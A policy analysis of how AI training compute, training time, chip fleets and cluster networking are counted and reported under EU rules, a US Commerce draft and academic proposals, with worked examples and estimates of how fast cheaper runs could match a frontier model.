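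#### Merged models

When a developer combines the parameters of several models into one, the Commission adds up the training compute of all the original models. Erben and colleagues would count any shared starting model once and add the compute used to train each version separately.

They make an exception when a developer builds a mixture of experts starting from existing models, and would then count only the largest model's compute. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would count as 10^26 operations under the Commission's rule and 10^25 under theirs. They admit that a developer could exploit this by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's sum prevents this, though it may overstate what the combined model can do.

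#### Number formats

Chips run faster with shorter number formats, but the Commission counts every operation equally, and so do Erben and colleagues in their guidance. They reason that two models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well, even if one used 32-bit numbers and the other 16-bit.

A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can report up to twice the compute from the same chips in the same time. If it still uses the 16-bit peak speed in the hardware formula, it will report half of what it should.

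Erben and colleagues do not count operations equally for an experimental design with 1-bit parameters. They suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with 0.16, based on how much less energy the simpler operations use. The result is an estimate of energy rather than a count of operations, so it is not comparable with figures calculated using 6.

#### One project, two totals

Suppose the Iowa developer spent 1.6 × 10^26 operations on the main run, 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, 3 × 10^26 on a private teacher model and 5 × 10^25 on a run that it abandoned. Only the first two count under the Commission's rules, so the total is 2 × 10^26. Under Casper and colleagues' principles, all four count and the total is 5.5 × 10^26. The difference between these totals is far larger than the difference between the two methods of calculation.

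| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it only reduces risk |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | Counts only if it depends on the model's current state | Counts |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
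| Abandoned runs | Do not count | Do not count | Count |
| Models merged into one | Sum of all | Shared base once, plus each model's own training | Count, unless others had released them openly |

### Seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues' full list also covers how developers should report and how lawmakers should set thresholds:

1. Count all the money and compute that the developer spends on the project.
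2. Leave out models and data that others had already made freely available.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger a duty.
7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

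Under the second principle, a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the total. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting the compute behind anything the same developer released within a set period before the project began, such as six months.

Even with that safeguard, the principle is a poor fit for an office concerned with capabilities. If a company downloads an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 10^24 of its own, Casper and colleagues would record only the 10^24. The finished model keeps most of what it learned in the earlier training, so the Commission's approach of including the compute used to train existing weights better indicates what the model might be able to do.

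The third principle is meant to avoid penalising safety work. The Commission partly follows it by leaving evaluations and red-teaming out of the count. Safety training is harder to exempt because it changes the model's parameters and may make the model more capable. For that reason, Erben and colleagues advise against exempting it, whereas Casper and colleagues would let developers argue for an exemption in an auditable report.

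Of the ideas on the list, the itemised report is the most useful to a coordinating office. If a developer gives separate figures for the main run, the later training, the teacher model and the abandoned work, officials can add up the ones relevant to their question without having to settle which total is correct.

### How much error to allow

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method, provided they judge, as best they can, that the result is within 30% of the true amount. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

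A 30% margin makes cases near the threshold uncertain. A developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 operations may have passed 10^25. The two significant figures in the Code of Practice also seem too precise, since a report of 2.4 × 10^25 could mean anything from about 1.7 to 3.1 × 10^25.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases in which developers would register advanced models before release. Developers would report a compute figure that covers initial training and everything after it, and this figure should be within 10% of an independent assessment.

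A 10% limit on error in the compute estimate is probably too strict. The shortcut formula alone was about 7% off for Llama, and the average gap between the two methods is 40%. The limit also conflicts with the other proposed limits, which allow a 10% error in the number of parameters and a 5% error in the number of tokens. A developer that multiplied figures that were too high by those amounts would overestimate compute by more than 15%. A 10% limit could work if the assessor had the same logs and followed the same counting rules as the developer, but agreeing on the rules would improve accuracy more than tightening the limit.

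### Which other models to test

The IAPS researchers' idea of testing other models trained on a similar scale assumes that compute indicates ability. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. Their paper, *Training Compute Thresholds*, is earlier than the Joint Research Centre study with the same main title.

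However, the correlation changes over time as developers find more efficient methods. To measure how fast, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, which let them compare old and new models even if nobody had given both the same test.

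They then had to separate the gains from bigger runs from the gains from better methods. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of different sizes in the same way, so differences in ability should come from compute. They fitted this equation:

ability = k × log(compute) + b

Let k be the benefit of extra compute and b the quality of the methods. On average, k was 0.168 across the Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is about six, so each year a developer needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same ability.

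An office searching for models as capable as a known dangerous one could adjust for when each model was trained. If the dangerous model took 2 × 10^26 operations, a model from a year later might match it with about 3 × 10^25. A model from a year earlier would have needed about 1.2 × 10^27, so officials could put older models that used the same compute as the dangerous one lower on the list. Without this adjustment, they would look for models near 2 × 10^26 and overlook newer ones that used less compute.

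The correction is rough and applies to general ability. Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than expected from their overall ability, and Google's Gemini models did better than expected on a test involving images. An office worried about hacking would therefore also want to test models that are unusually good at coding for their size.

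Erben and colleagues also warn that compute poorly predicts performance on any single task. For example, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on a set of school mathematics problems. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, which took about 2% of its original training compute. If a dangerous skill can be taught with so little extra compute, total compute is a poor indicator of whether a model has it. Officials can reasonably use compute to decide which models to test first, but low compute is a weak reason not to test a model.

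### How soon a cheaper run could match it

A thousand H100s running for a month would supply one two-hundredth of the compute used in the Iowa run. To judge how long defenders have, the office could estimate when that will be enough to train a similar model. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a constant factor each year, the wait in years is the logarithm of 200 divided by the logarithm of that factor.

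| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a 200-fold fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite (halving every eight to nine months) | 2.5 to 2.8 times | 5 to 6 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 2.4 years |
| Ho and colleagues, high end of the range | 50 times | 16 months |
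| Ho and colleagues, low end of the range | 1 time (no fall) | Never |

The range is wide mainly because k is uncertain. Each Llama generation contributed only four models. The Llama 2 models alone imply a fourfold yearly fall and the Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold one, a difference Ho and colleagues could not explain. They also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, but they had too little data to test this.

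Errors in the compute figure hardly matter compared with this. With a sixfold fall each year, a 30% error moves the forecast by less than two months and a 10% error by less than three weeks. An office that asked for McKernon and colleagues' accuracy would learn almost nothing more about how much time it had.

The real wait may be shorter than three years for several reasons. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because a distilled model's own training compute does not reflect all the computing behind it. But someone copying a dangerous capability with little compute might well use distillation, especially if the stronger model is available to the public. Progress may also be faster for difficult abilities. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) checks an earlier estimate of progress and finds that the rate could vary about tenfold with the performance level researchers choose,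 with easy levels making progress look slower.

Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' abilities began to rise about twice as fast around April 2024. A forecast made in September 2024 would still have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers then adopted reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models suggest that efficiency has kept improving quickly since then.

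On the other hand, a general rate could be too fast for a capability that depends on rare data or unusual expertise. An office could give defenders a middle estimate of three years but should tell them to prepare for half that.

### Compute spent after the main run

A single compute total is becoming harder to interpret because developers now use a larger share of compute after initial training. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its initial training. For DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that later training to improve reasoning took about 20% of the compute. Few developers publish such figures, so nobody outside the companies knows how typical these two models are.

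Later training can affect a model more than the small amount of compute it uses would suggest. The Allen Institute for AI took the Llama model and trained it further to produce answers that people would prefer. One step in that process used about 5 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original compute, and raised the model's average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain is modest, but an official who saw only the total compute, rounded to two significant figures, could not have noticed the step.

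This weakens both of the office's inferences. Two models with the same total compute may have very different abilities if one developer used far more of it for reinforcement learning. And if the dangerous skill came from later training, a second company may not need to repeat the main run, because it can start from an open model of similar quality. In the Iowa example, that would cut the compute needed from 2 × 10^26 operations to 4 × 10^25 without any improvement in methods.

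The EU rules leave a gap for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Later training that makes up 20% of the total, as at DeepSeek, equals a quarter of the initial compute. A company that did that much further training on another developer's model would therefore fall below the threshold.

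The training figure does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions, although reasoning models can often do better with more of it. A report of test results would need to include how much compute the testers allowed.

An itemised report would help with the rest, especially if it also named any existing model or teacher that the developer used. Officials reading the Iowa developer's report would then know to ask about a second, probably stronger model.

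## Training time

The IAPS researchers put "training time" on their list without saying what they meant by it. It could refer to any of these:

- the dates on which training started and finished
- the elapsed days between those dates
- the days on which the chips were actually computing
- the chip-hours (GPU-hours, if the chips are GPUs)

Suppose a developer starts training on 1 March with 10,000 chips. After 40 days, engineers find a fault in the data and stop training for 20 days to fix it. They then train for 30 more days and finish with 30 days of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run) on 1,000 chips.

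| Measure | Main run | Main run and post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | 1 March to 29 May | 1 March to 28 June |
| Elapsed days | 90 | 120 |
| Days of active computing | 70 | 100 |
| Chip-hours | 16.8 million | 17.5 million |

An honest developer could therefore answer 70, 90, 100 or 120 days. An official who multiplied the longest answer by 10,000 chips would get 28.8 million chip-hours, 64% more than the true total, and would overestimate the compute by the same proportion.

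### How real runs stop, restart and grow

The 20-day pause is hypothetical, but short interruptions are routine. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. Lablup's own data cover 224 training sessions logged over 73 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips. The median downtime after a failure on that cluster was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours when staff restarted it by hand.

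The share of elapsed time lost this way depends on the job. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes a job on 128 H100s that lasted 151.5 minutes, of which 90 minutes, or about 60%, went on effective training. Most of the rest went on starting up and compiling the code. Recommendation models use shorter jobs than language models and restart more often, so the effective share is probably higher for a long language-model run. Still, a developer has to measure utilisation over the same period that it counts as training time. If the chips reach 40% utilisation while training but train for only 90% of the elapsed days, multiplying elapsed days by 40% overstates the compute by 11%.

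Training time, chip-hours and operations diverge further in post-training. *EngGPT2* (2026), which documents a language model trained on Nvidia A100s, reports that a stage teaching the model to handle long texts took about 20 hours and post-training took about ten days. Post-training took twelve times as long but used only twice the chip-hours (4,000 against 2,000). It performed only 16% more operations because utilisation was much lower.

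A developer may also continue training a model after releasing it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of a 32-billion-parameter model. The first 9.5 days used 512 H100s and the next 35 used 1,024. After the release, the developers continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1. This lengthened the training by 38%, but added only about 8% to the chip-hours the developers had reserved on their cluster.

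Of the four measures, chip-hours are the most useful for estimating compute, and relatively easy to check because cloud companies charge for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing information and basic data on hardware use would probably let providers work out how much compute a job consumed. Developers should say whether they are reporting hours reserved or hours used. For example, the Olmo developers' cost estimate of $2.75 million, at $2 per chip-hour, corresponds to all 1,024 chips for all 56 days, including the period when the main run used half of them.

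### What the EU form means by it

The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the EU's code of practice lets the developer choose the period but requires a description of it. The calendar days on the form are "wall clock days", so they include any pauses.

This is a reasonable solution, since an official can at least see what the number covers. But developers only need to report one significant figure, so the developer in the example could report 120 days as 100. In the version for national authorities, the same developer could choose "1–3 months" or "3–6 months" depending on whether it counted post-training.

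The form also has entries for release dates but not for training dates. Training dates help an official judge how old a model's methods are and how long the developer had the model before anyone else did. They need a definition too. On its Nemotron 3 Ultra page, NVIDIA (2026) gives the model's dates as December 2025 to April 2026 but says the post-training data run to May 2026. Either the dates leave out the last part of post-training or one of the entries is wrong.

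### From chips to days

With the number of chips and their speed, anyone can estimate how long a run must take. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Changing only the number of chips gives these times:

| Chips | Time to 10^25 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
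| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 50,000 | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 500,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

The bottom rows are probably optimistic, because utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows and failures become more common. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour.

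The top right corner is unrealistic for a different reason, which is that nobody would train one model for eight years. A developer who starts early gets more days of computing but is stuck with older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve by a factor of g each year, then for a fixed finishing date the value of a run lasting d years is roughly proportional to

d × g^(−d)

which is largest when d = 1/ln(g). The research group Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, so g is about 4 and the best length is 8.6 months. With the sixfold yearly improvement in methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would be under six months.

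Epoch AI also found that the training time of leading language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the 90% range is August 2025 to September 2029.

Training time is almost useless for judging the size of a run without a chip count. Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300s in just over 30 days, about as long as the 100,000 chips in the calculation would need to reach 10^26 operations. An Epoch AI list of older models includes a 2010 language model that took 21 days and 5.4 × 10^16 operations to train, nearly two billion times fewer than 10^26.

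### How long a rival would need

To estimate how long a rival would need for the same training run, the office should divide the run's chip-hours by the rival's number of chips, rather than use the Iowa developer's 90 days. The Iowa run used about 130 million H100-hours, so a rival with 10,000 H100s and equally good engineers would need about 13,000 hours, or 18 months.

Even that is too long if the rival can benefit from better methods. Suppose it waits six months while the compute needed for the same ability falls at the sixfold yearly rate. It then needs about 40% of the original chip-hours and can finish in a little over seven months, so the whole process takes 13 months instead of 18. An office that simply divided chip-hours by chips would therefore give defenders five months too many. (The estimate assumes that the rival learns of the improvements, which is less likely if leading developers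 keep them secret.)

If the office already has a good compute figure, it can make the same estimate from that and the speed of the rival's cluster, so chip-hours are mainly a cross-check. Planned dates are still useful because the office can't tell from the compute figure when a model will exist.

### How much warning a notice gives

The Iowa run passes 10^26 operations on day 45. If the developer had to notify the government within two weeks of that point, officials would have about a month before training ended. On 500,000 chips, the same run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take 12 days, so training would end before the notice was due. A lower threshold would not fix this, because the larger cluster would pass 10^25 operations on the first day and the developer would still have two weeks to file.

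Basing the deadline on the start of the run would fix this. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate their total compute before the main run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two weeks start when they make it. If it doesn't, they should keep monitoring their compute, including after release. A developer that makes its estimate months ahead will give plenty of warning, but one that makes it the day before starting could finish a 12-day run before the notice is due. The guidelines also don't list the planned dates among the contents of the notice, so an official could learn that a large model was coming but not when.

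### Before, during or after training

McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model later, just before giving the public access to it. They acknowledge that earlier registration would give officials more time, but point out that developers don't know at that stage how capable the model will be or how much compute fine-tuning will take. Early registration would also create paperwork for models that never reach the public, such as some of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They also argue that release greatly increases the danger, because many more people can then look for harmful uses that the developer did not expect.

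The point about accuracy is right for test results but weaker for advance notice of a run. An official who wants to book testers for December needs a finishing date that is correct to within a few weeks, but can accept a large error in the compute figure. The paperwork argument is also weaker at their own compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A run that size takes about 70 million H100-hours, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour, and few companies will do many of those as experiments.

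Their case is weakest on models that a company uses only internally, because a rule based on public release would never require the company to register them. According to OpenAI's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese news outlet Yicai).

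McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm before release, for example if it escapes control during testing or someone steals its weights, and they want governments to eventually monitor development. They also observe that other industries register products before they can harm the public: drugs before clinical trials, pesticides before manufacture, and nuclear facilities from the design stage. By that standard, a developer should register a model before using it internally. They don't recommend this yet, partly because overseeing models during development would require much more government infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

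Europe has since taken a step in that direction. The Commission has been able to evaluate models before release since 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But officials need to know that an unreleased model exists before they can test it.

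An early notice would have given officials a date by which to ask for test results, although they could not have predicted the Hugging Face break-in from it.

McKernon and colleagues also want developers to check and update their entries twice a year. They think the quarterly reports in the Commerce draft would put constant pressure on companies without revealing much more about safety, while yearly updates would let the registry go out of date. Updates twice a year seem frequent enough for tracking released models but are too slow for warnings, since a company with 100,000 chips could complete six runs of 10^26 operations between updates.

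Deadlines tied to events would give more warning with less routine paperwork. A developer could report the planned dates and expected chip-hours at least a month before a large run, and send a correction if the finishing date moved by more than a few weeks. It would report measured figures and test results before staff began using the model for real work, and update them after any substantial further training. A company that trained one large model a year might file three or four short reports, about as many as under a quarterly rule, but officials would receive each one when they had a decision to make.

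## Chips and the network that joins them

An official needs to know the type of chip to judge compute from chip-hours. An Nvidia A100 has about a third of the H100's peak speed in 16-bit training, so 130 million A100-hours would supply about a third of the compute in the Iowa run. This is presumably why the IAPS list includes the type of chips as well as the quantity.

### The main kinds of chip

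Nvidia's GPUs are the most widely used training chips, and Nvidia sells them to cloud companies, AI developers and governments. Google designs tensor processing units (TPUs), which it uses for its own models and rents to customers. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium. Huawei makes Ascend chips, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.

A shorter number format speeds up training only on chips that support it. The A100, unlike the H100, does not support 8-bit floating-point numbers, so it gains nothing from a training method that relies on them.

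Memory matters because the model has to fit on the chips. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter, to store the parameter, the latest proposed change to it and running averages of past changes. A model with a trillion parameters needs 16 trillion bytes, and an H100 typically holds 80 billion, so at least 200 H100s have to share one copy of the model. These chips must constantly pass intermediate results to each other, and a chip with slow links to its neighbours spends much of its time waiting, whatever its peak speed.

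### Converting a mixed fleet

Officials who want to compare companies need a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. To convert a fleet, they multiply the number of each type of chip by its speed relative to an H100. Here is an invented fleet of 110,000 chips. "Chip B" stands for another maker's chip, and its speeds are illustrative.

| Chip | Quantity | 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | Fastest speed, 8-bit allowed | H100-equivalents, 8-bit allowed |
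| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Chip B | 40,000 | 0.5 | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
| A100 | 50,000 | 0.3 | 15,000 | 0.3 | 7,500 |
| Total | 110,000 | | 55,000 | | 47,500 |

The same fleet is equivalent to 55,000 or 47,500 H100s, depending on the format. The conversion also doesn't show whether the chips could work together. If they trained one model in step, with the work split equally, the faster chips would wait for the A100s, and the fleet would perform like 33,000 H100s. Giving the slower chips less work helps, but chips from different makers also need different software.

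Google has recently made it easier to train a model on a mix of chip types. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), eight groups of chips from different TPU types trained one small model together. The groups had different numbers of chips to allow for differences in memory, but the slowest group still ran 18% behind the fastest. When every group had to wait for the others, the system did useful work 84% of the time. Relaxing this requirement raised the figure to 100% and produced a model that was about as good.

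The developer should report the quantity of each type of chip, because officials can quickly convert that list into a total in H100-equivalents but can't recover the list from the total.

### What quantity and type are good for

The most immediate use of the chip details is to check the compute figure. An official can divide the reported compute by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the reported training time to get their utilisation. For the Iowa run this is 43%, which is ordinary. If the developer had reported 60,000 A100s and the same 90 days, utilisation would be over 140%, which is impossible. With 250,000 H100s it would be about 10%, and the official could ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. This check finds careless errors and clumsy lies, but a developer could evade it by understating its compute and number of chips by the same proportion.

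The chip figures also help an official judge who else could train a similar model, but the official also needs to know what chips other companies own. The exact type of chip matters less for this purpose, because a rival with TPUs can match a run on H100s if it has enough total capacity and adapts its software.

Export controls are the only use that requires the exact chip type. The US restricts sales of powerful chips to China and some other countries, and DIGITIMES reported in 2023 that the threshold was a processing score of 4,800. The score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000 with either 16-bit numbers (1,000 × 16) or 8-bit numbers (2,000 × 8), so the score avoids the ambiguity of a plain count of operations.

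But a US company that trains on H100s in Iowa doesn't break any export rules, and most reports to a US office would come from companies like that. The type of chip would matter for export rules mainly when the cluster is abroad or a foreign company is using it, including by remote access.

### How seldom developers disclose their hardware

Officials can't simply look this information up. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in early May 2026 and reported results for 3,876. Their software searched each model's description page, any linked research paper and any public code for signs of a chip maker's products. A strong sign, such as Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough to identify the chip maker. When the signs were weaker, a language model decided.

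The study found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models, or 41%, and no sign of any training hardware for at least 40%. The true rate of disclosure is probably lower. A developer might mention CUDA only because users need it to run the finished model, and the software could wrongly count that as information about training. The study also looked for who made the chips, not how many there were, so a model could count as disclosed without the figure an official most needs.

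The leading closed models are no better documented than popular downloadable models, most of which are much smaller than the models a reporting law would cover. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models, and some of that information comes from sources other than the developer. Public sources link Anthropic and OpenAI to Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, but neither company says which chips trained which model.

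Developers also use more than one type of chip for the same model. Amazon used both Trainium and Nvidia chips for Nova Pro, and Baidu used Ascend and Nvidia chips for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. According to reports the study cites, DeepSeek also mixed chips for V4. A form with a single box for "chip type" would therefore produce misleading answers.

The hardware that runs a finished model can matter too. Ríos and colleagues cite a test in which one model, GLM-4.6, scored anywhere from about 0% to 85% on difficult science questions, depending on which company was running it. Faulty software settings are a likelier cause than the chips, which probably can't explain such a large gap on their own. An agency that repeated a developer's tests on a badly configured system could miss a dangerous capability. The developer should therefore describe the system it used for testing alongside the results, although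 the compute list doesn't include this.

### Why training needs a fast network

In the most common arrangement, called data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different slices of the data. Each group calculates how its copy should change, the groups average their changes, and every copy applies the average before the next step begins. A large training run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if any part of the process is slow, the other GPUs sit idle.

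NVIDIA sells separate networking products for links inside a rack, across a data centre and between data centres. Its recent racks connect 72 GPUs with links that carry about 7,000 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) in each direction per GPU. Connections from the rack to the rest of the data centre are much slower. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes racks with 400 Gbit/s of outside connections per GPU, and Converge Digest reports 800 Gbit/s at Microsoft's newest sites. Engineers therefore try to keep the chips that share one copy of the model close together, and use the slower network to average changes across copies.

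Distance makes this harder because the connection between two sites is usually a bottleneck that all the chips share. Suppose the Iowa developer splits its 60,000 H100s between two sites. The model has a trillion parameters, and the developer processes 60 million tokens at each step, close to the maximum DeepSeek used for V3. One step takes 3.6 × 10^20 operations, or 14 seconds at 43% utilisation. Each site then sends 16 trillion bits to the other, with one 16-bit number for each parameter.

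| Total speed of the link between sites | Time to exchange updates | Share of each step spent waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 Gbit/s | 53 minutes | 99.6% |
| 300 Gbit/s | 53 seconds | 79% |
| 10 Tbit/s | 1.6 seconds | 10% |
| 100 Tbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 1% |

(The table assumes that the chips stop computing while they exchange updates. In practice, engineers overlap the two where they can.)

Bandwidth also limits how large a cluster can usefully be. If the developer doubles the number of chips, each step needs only 7 seconds of computing, but the exchange takes as long as before. With the 10 Tbit/s link, the share of time spent waiting rises from 10% to 19%. The developer could process more tokens at each step to keep the chips busy, but Epoch AI points out that the returns diminish sharply beyond a certain size.

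### The Commerce test, part by part

The cluster trigger in the Commerce draft covered machines "transitively connected by data center networking" faster than 300 Gbit/s if their combined theoretical maximum for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second "without sparsity".

"Transitively" means that machines count as one cluster if a chain of fast links joins them. If machine A connects to B and B connects to C, all three belong to the cluster even without a direct link from A to C. If the definition required direct links, almost no large cluster would qualify, since engineers don't run a cable between every pair of machines.

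"Theoretical maximum" means peak speed, so the owner doesn't need to estimate utilisation. "Without sparsity" excludes a feature that lets some chips skip certain zeros in a calculation. The feature doubles the speed in Nvidia's advertisements but is of little use in most training. Under a note in the Federal Register, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Without this rule, one owner could report half the speed that another reports for identical machines.

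Reaching the threshold of 10^20 takes 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed or 50,000 at their 8-bit speed. The draft didn't specify a number format, so an owner of 70,000 H100s couldn't have known whether it had to report. The mixed fleet in the earlier table reaches 5.5 × 10^19 in 16-bit and 9.5 × 10^19 with 8-bit allowed, so it falls below the threshold either way.

Newer chips lower the number further. Epoch AI's figures imply that each of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs can perform about 5.4 × 10^15 operations per second, probably with 8-bit numbers. About 18,500 of them, filling fewer than 260 racks, would reach the threshold.

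The draft also left unclear whether the 300 Gbit/s threshold applied to each machine or to each link. A machine with eight 200 Gbit/s ports has 1,600 Gbit/s in total but no single link above 300 Gbit/s, so a cluster of these machines would qualify only if the threshold applied to each machine.

President Biden's order had counted only machines in a single data centre, on a network of over 100 Gbit/s. Commerce's draft also dropped the single-site condition, a change that may have mattered more. Microsoft has since linked data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire, so they can work on the same training job. If each site had a capacity of 6 × 10^19, neither would have met the order's test. The two might have counted as one cluster under the draft, but only if a private cable across five states counts as "data center networking", a term the draft did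 not define.

#### Is 10^20 too high?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, responded to the draft with *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), which suggests in a footnote that 10^19 might be better. A cluster well below 10^20 could also train a model above the 10^26 threshold, and Chaudhry reasons that one at 10^19 would need about a quarter of a year.

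That is roughly right at peak speed, where the run would take 116 days, but at 40% utilisation it would take nine and a half months. To finish in 90 days at that utilisation, a company would need about 3 × 10^19, which is still only about 5,600 GB200s. A threshold there would fit Chaudhry's purpose better and cover fewer companies.

### What the network adds to a chip count

Suppose two companies each have 100,000 H100s, so their totals in H100-equivalents are identical. One has all its chips on a fast network at a single site. The other has 10,000 in each of ten cities, joined only by ordinary internet connections. With conventional training, the first can reach 10^26 operations in about a month, while the second has to use one site at a time and would need more than nine months. An official who wants to know who could train a large model soon therefore needs to know about the network as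 well as the chips.

The networking entry adds much less for a finished model. If the Iowa developer says that 60,000 chips trained one model, the chips were evidently able to work together. The entry could still help check the reported utilisation. If a 300 Gbit/s link joined two sites, the waiting time in the earlier table would cut utilisation from 43% to about 9%. A developer that reported that link and 43% utilisation would have to explain how it got around the delay, though good explanations now exist.

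### Training across several sites

One way to train across sites is to build much faster links. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, across data centres that Epoch AI says are about 1,000 km apart. NVIDIA's software sent updates in small pieces while the chips continued computing, which hid much of the delay.

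Epoch AI also worked out whether this could continue at a far larger scale. Its hypothetical run would train a model of 72 trillion parameters across 23 sites, using 10 gigawatts of power and a 4,800 km network. Signals would travel the length of the network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is a minor problem. The sites would need links of 6,000 Tbit/s, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. On this estimate, the cost of the network would not stop a rich company, though the estimate leaves out much of the difficulty of getting permits and keeping such a system running.

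Sites can instead exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the overall change in its parameters. The sites combine their changes, update the shared model and start again. A later version sends the model one piece at a time while training continues, and uses 4-bit numbers for the updates. According to Epoch AI, these techniques together cut the bandwidth needed about a hundredfold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

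If the two Iowa sites exchange 4-bit updates once every 100 steps, each site sends 4 trillion bits every 1,400 seconds. That averages about 3 Gbit/s, one hundredth of the speed in the Commerce test.

#### How well it works

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions on links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, while conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s. On a set of tests, models that Google trained with the method averaged 64.1% and those it trained conventionally averaged 64.4%, so the method reduced ability little, if at all.

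*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that researchers had mostly measured how well such models predict text and had rarely tested them on tasks. The Google tests partly address this concern because they include tasks. However, the comparisons in Douillard and colleagues' paper stop at 9 billion parameters, and leading models are probably much larger.

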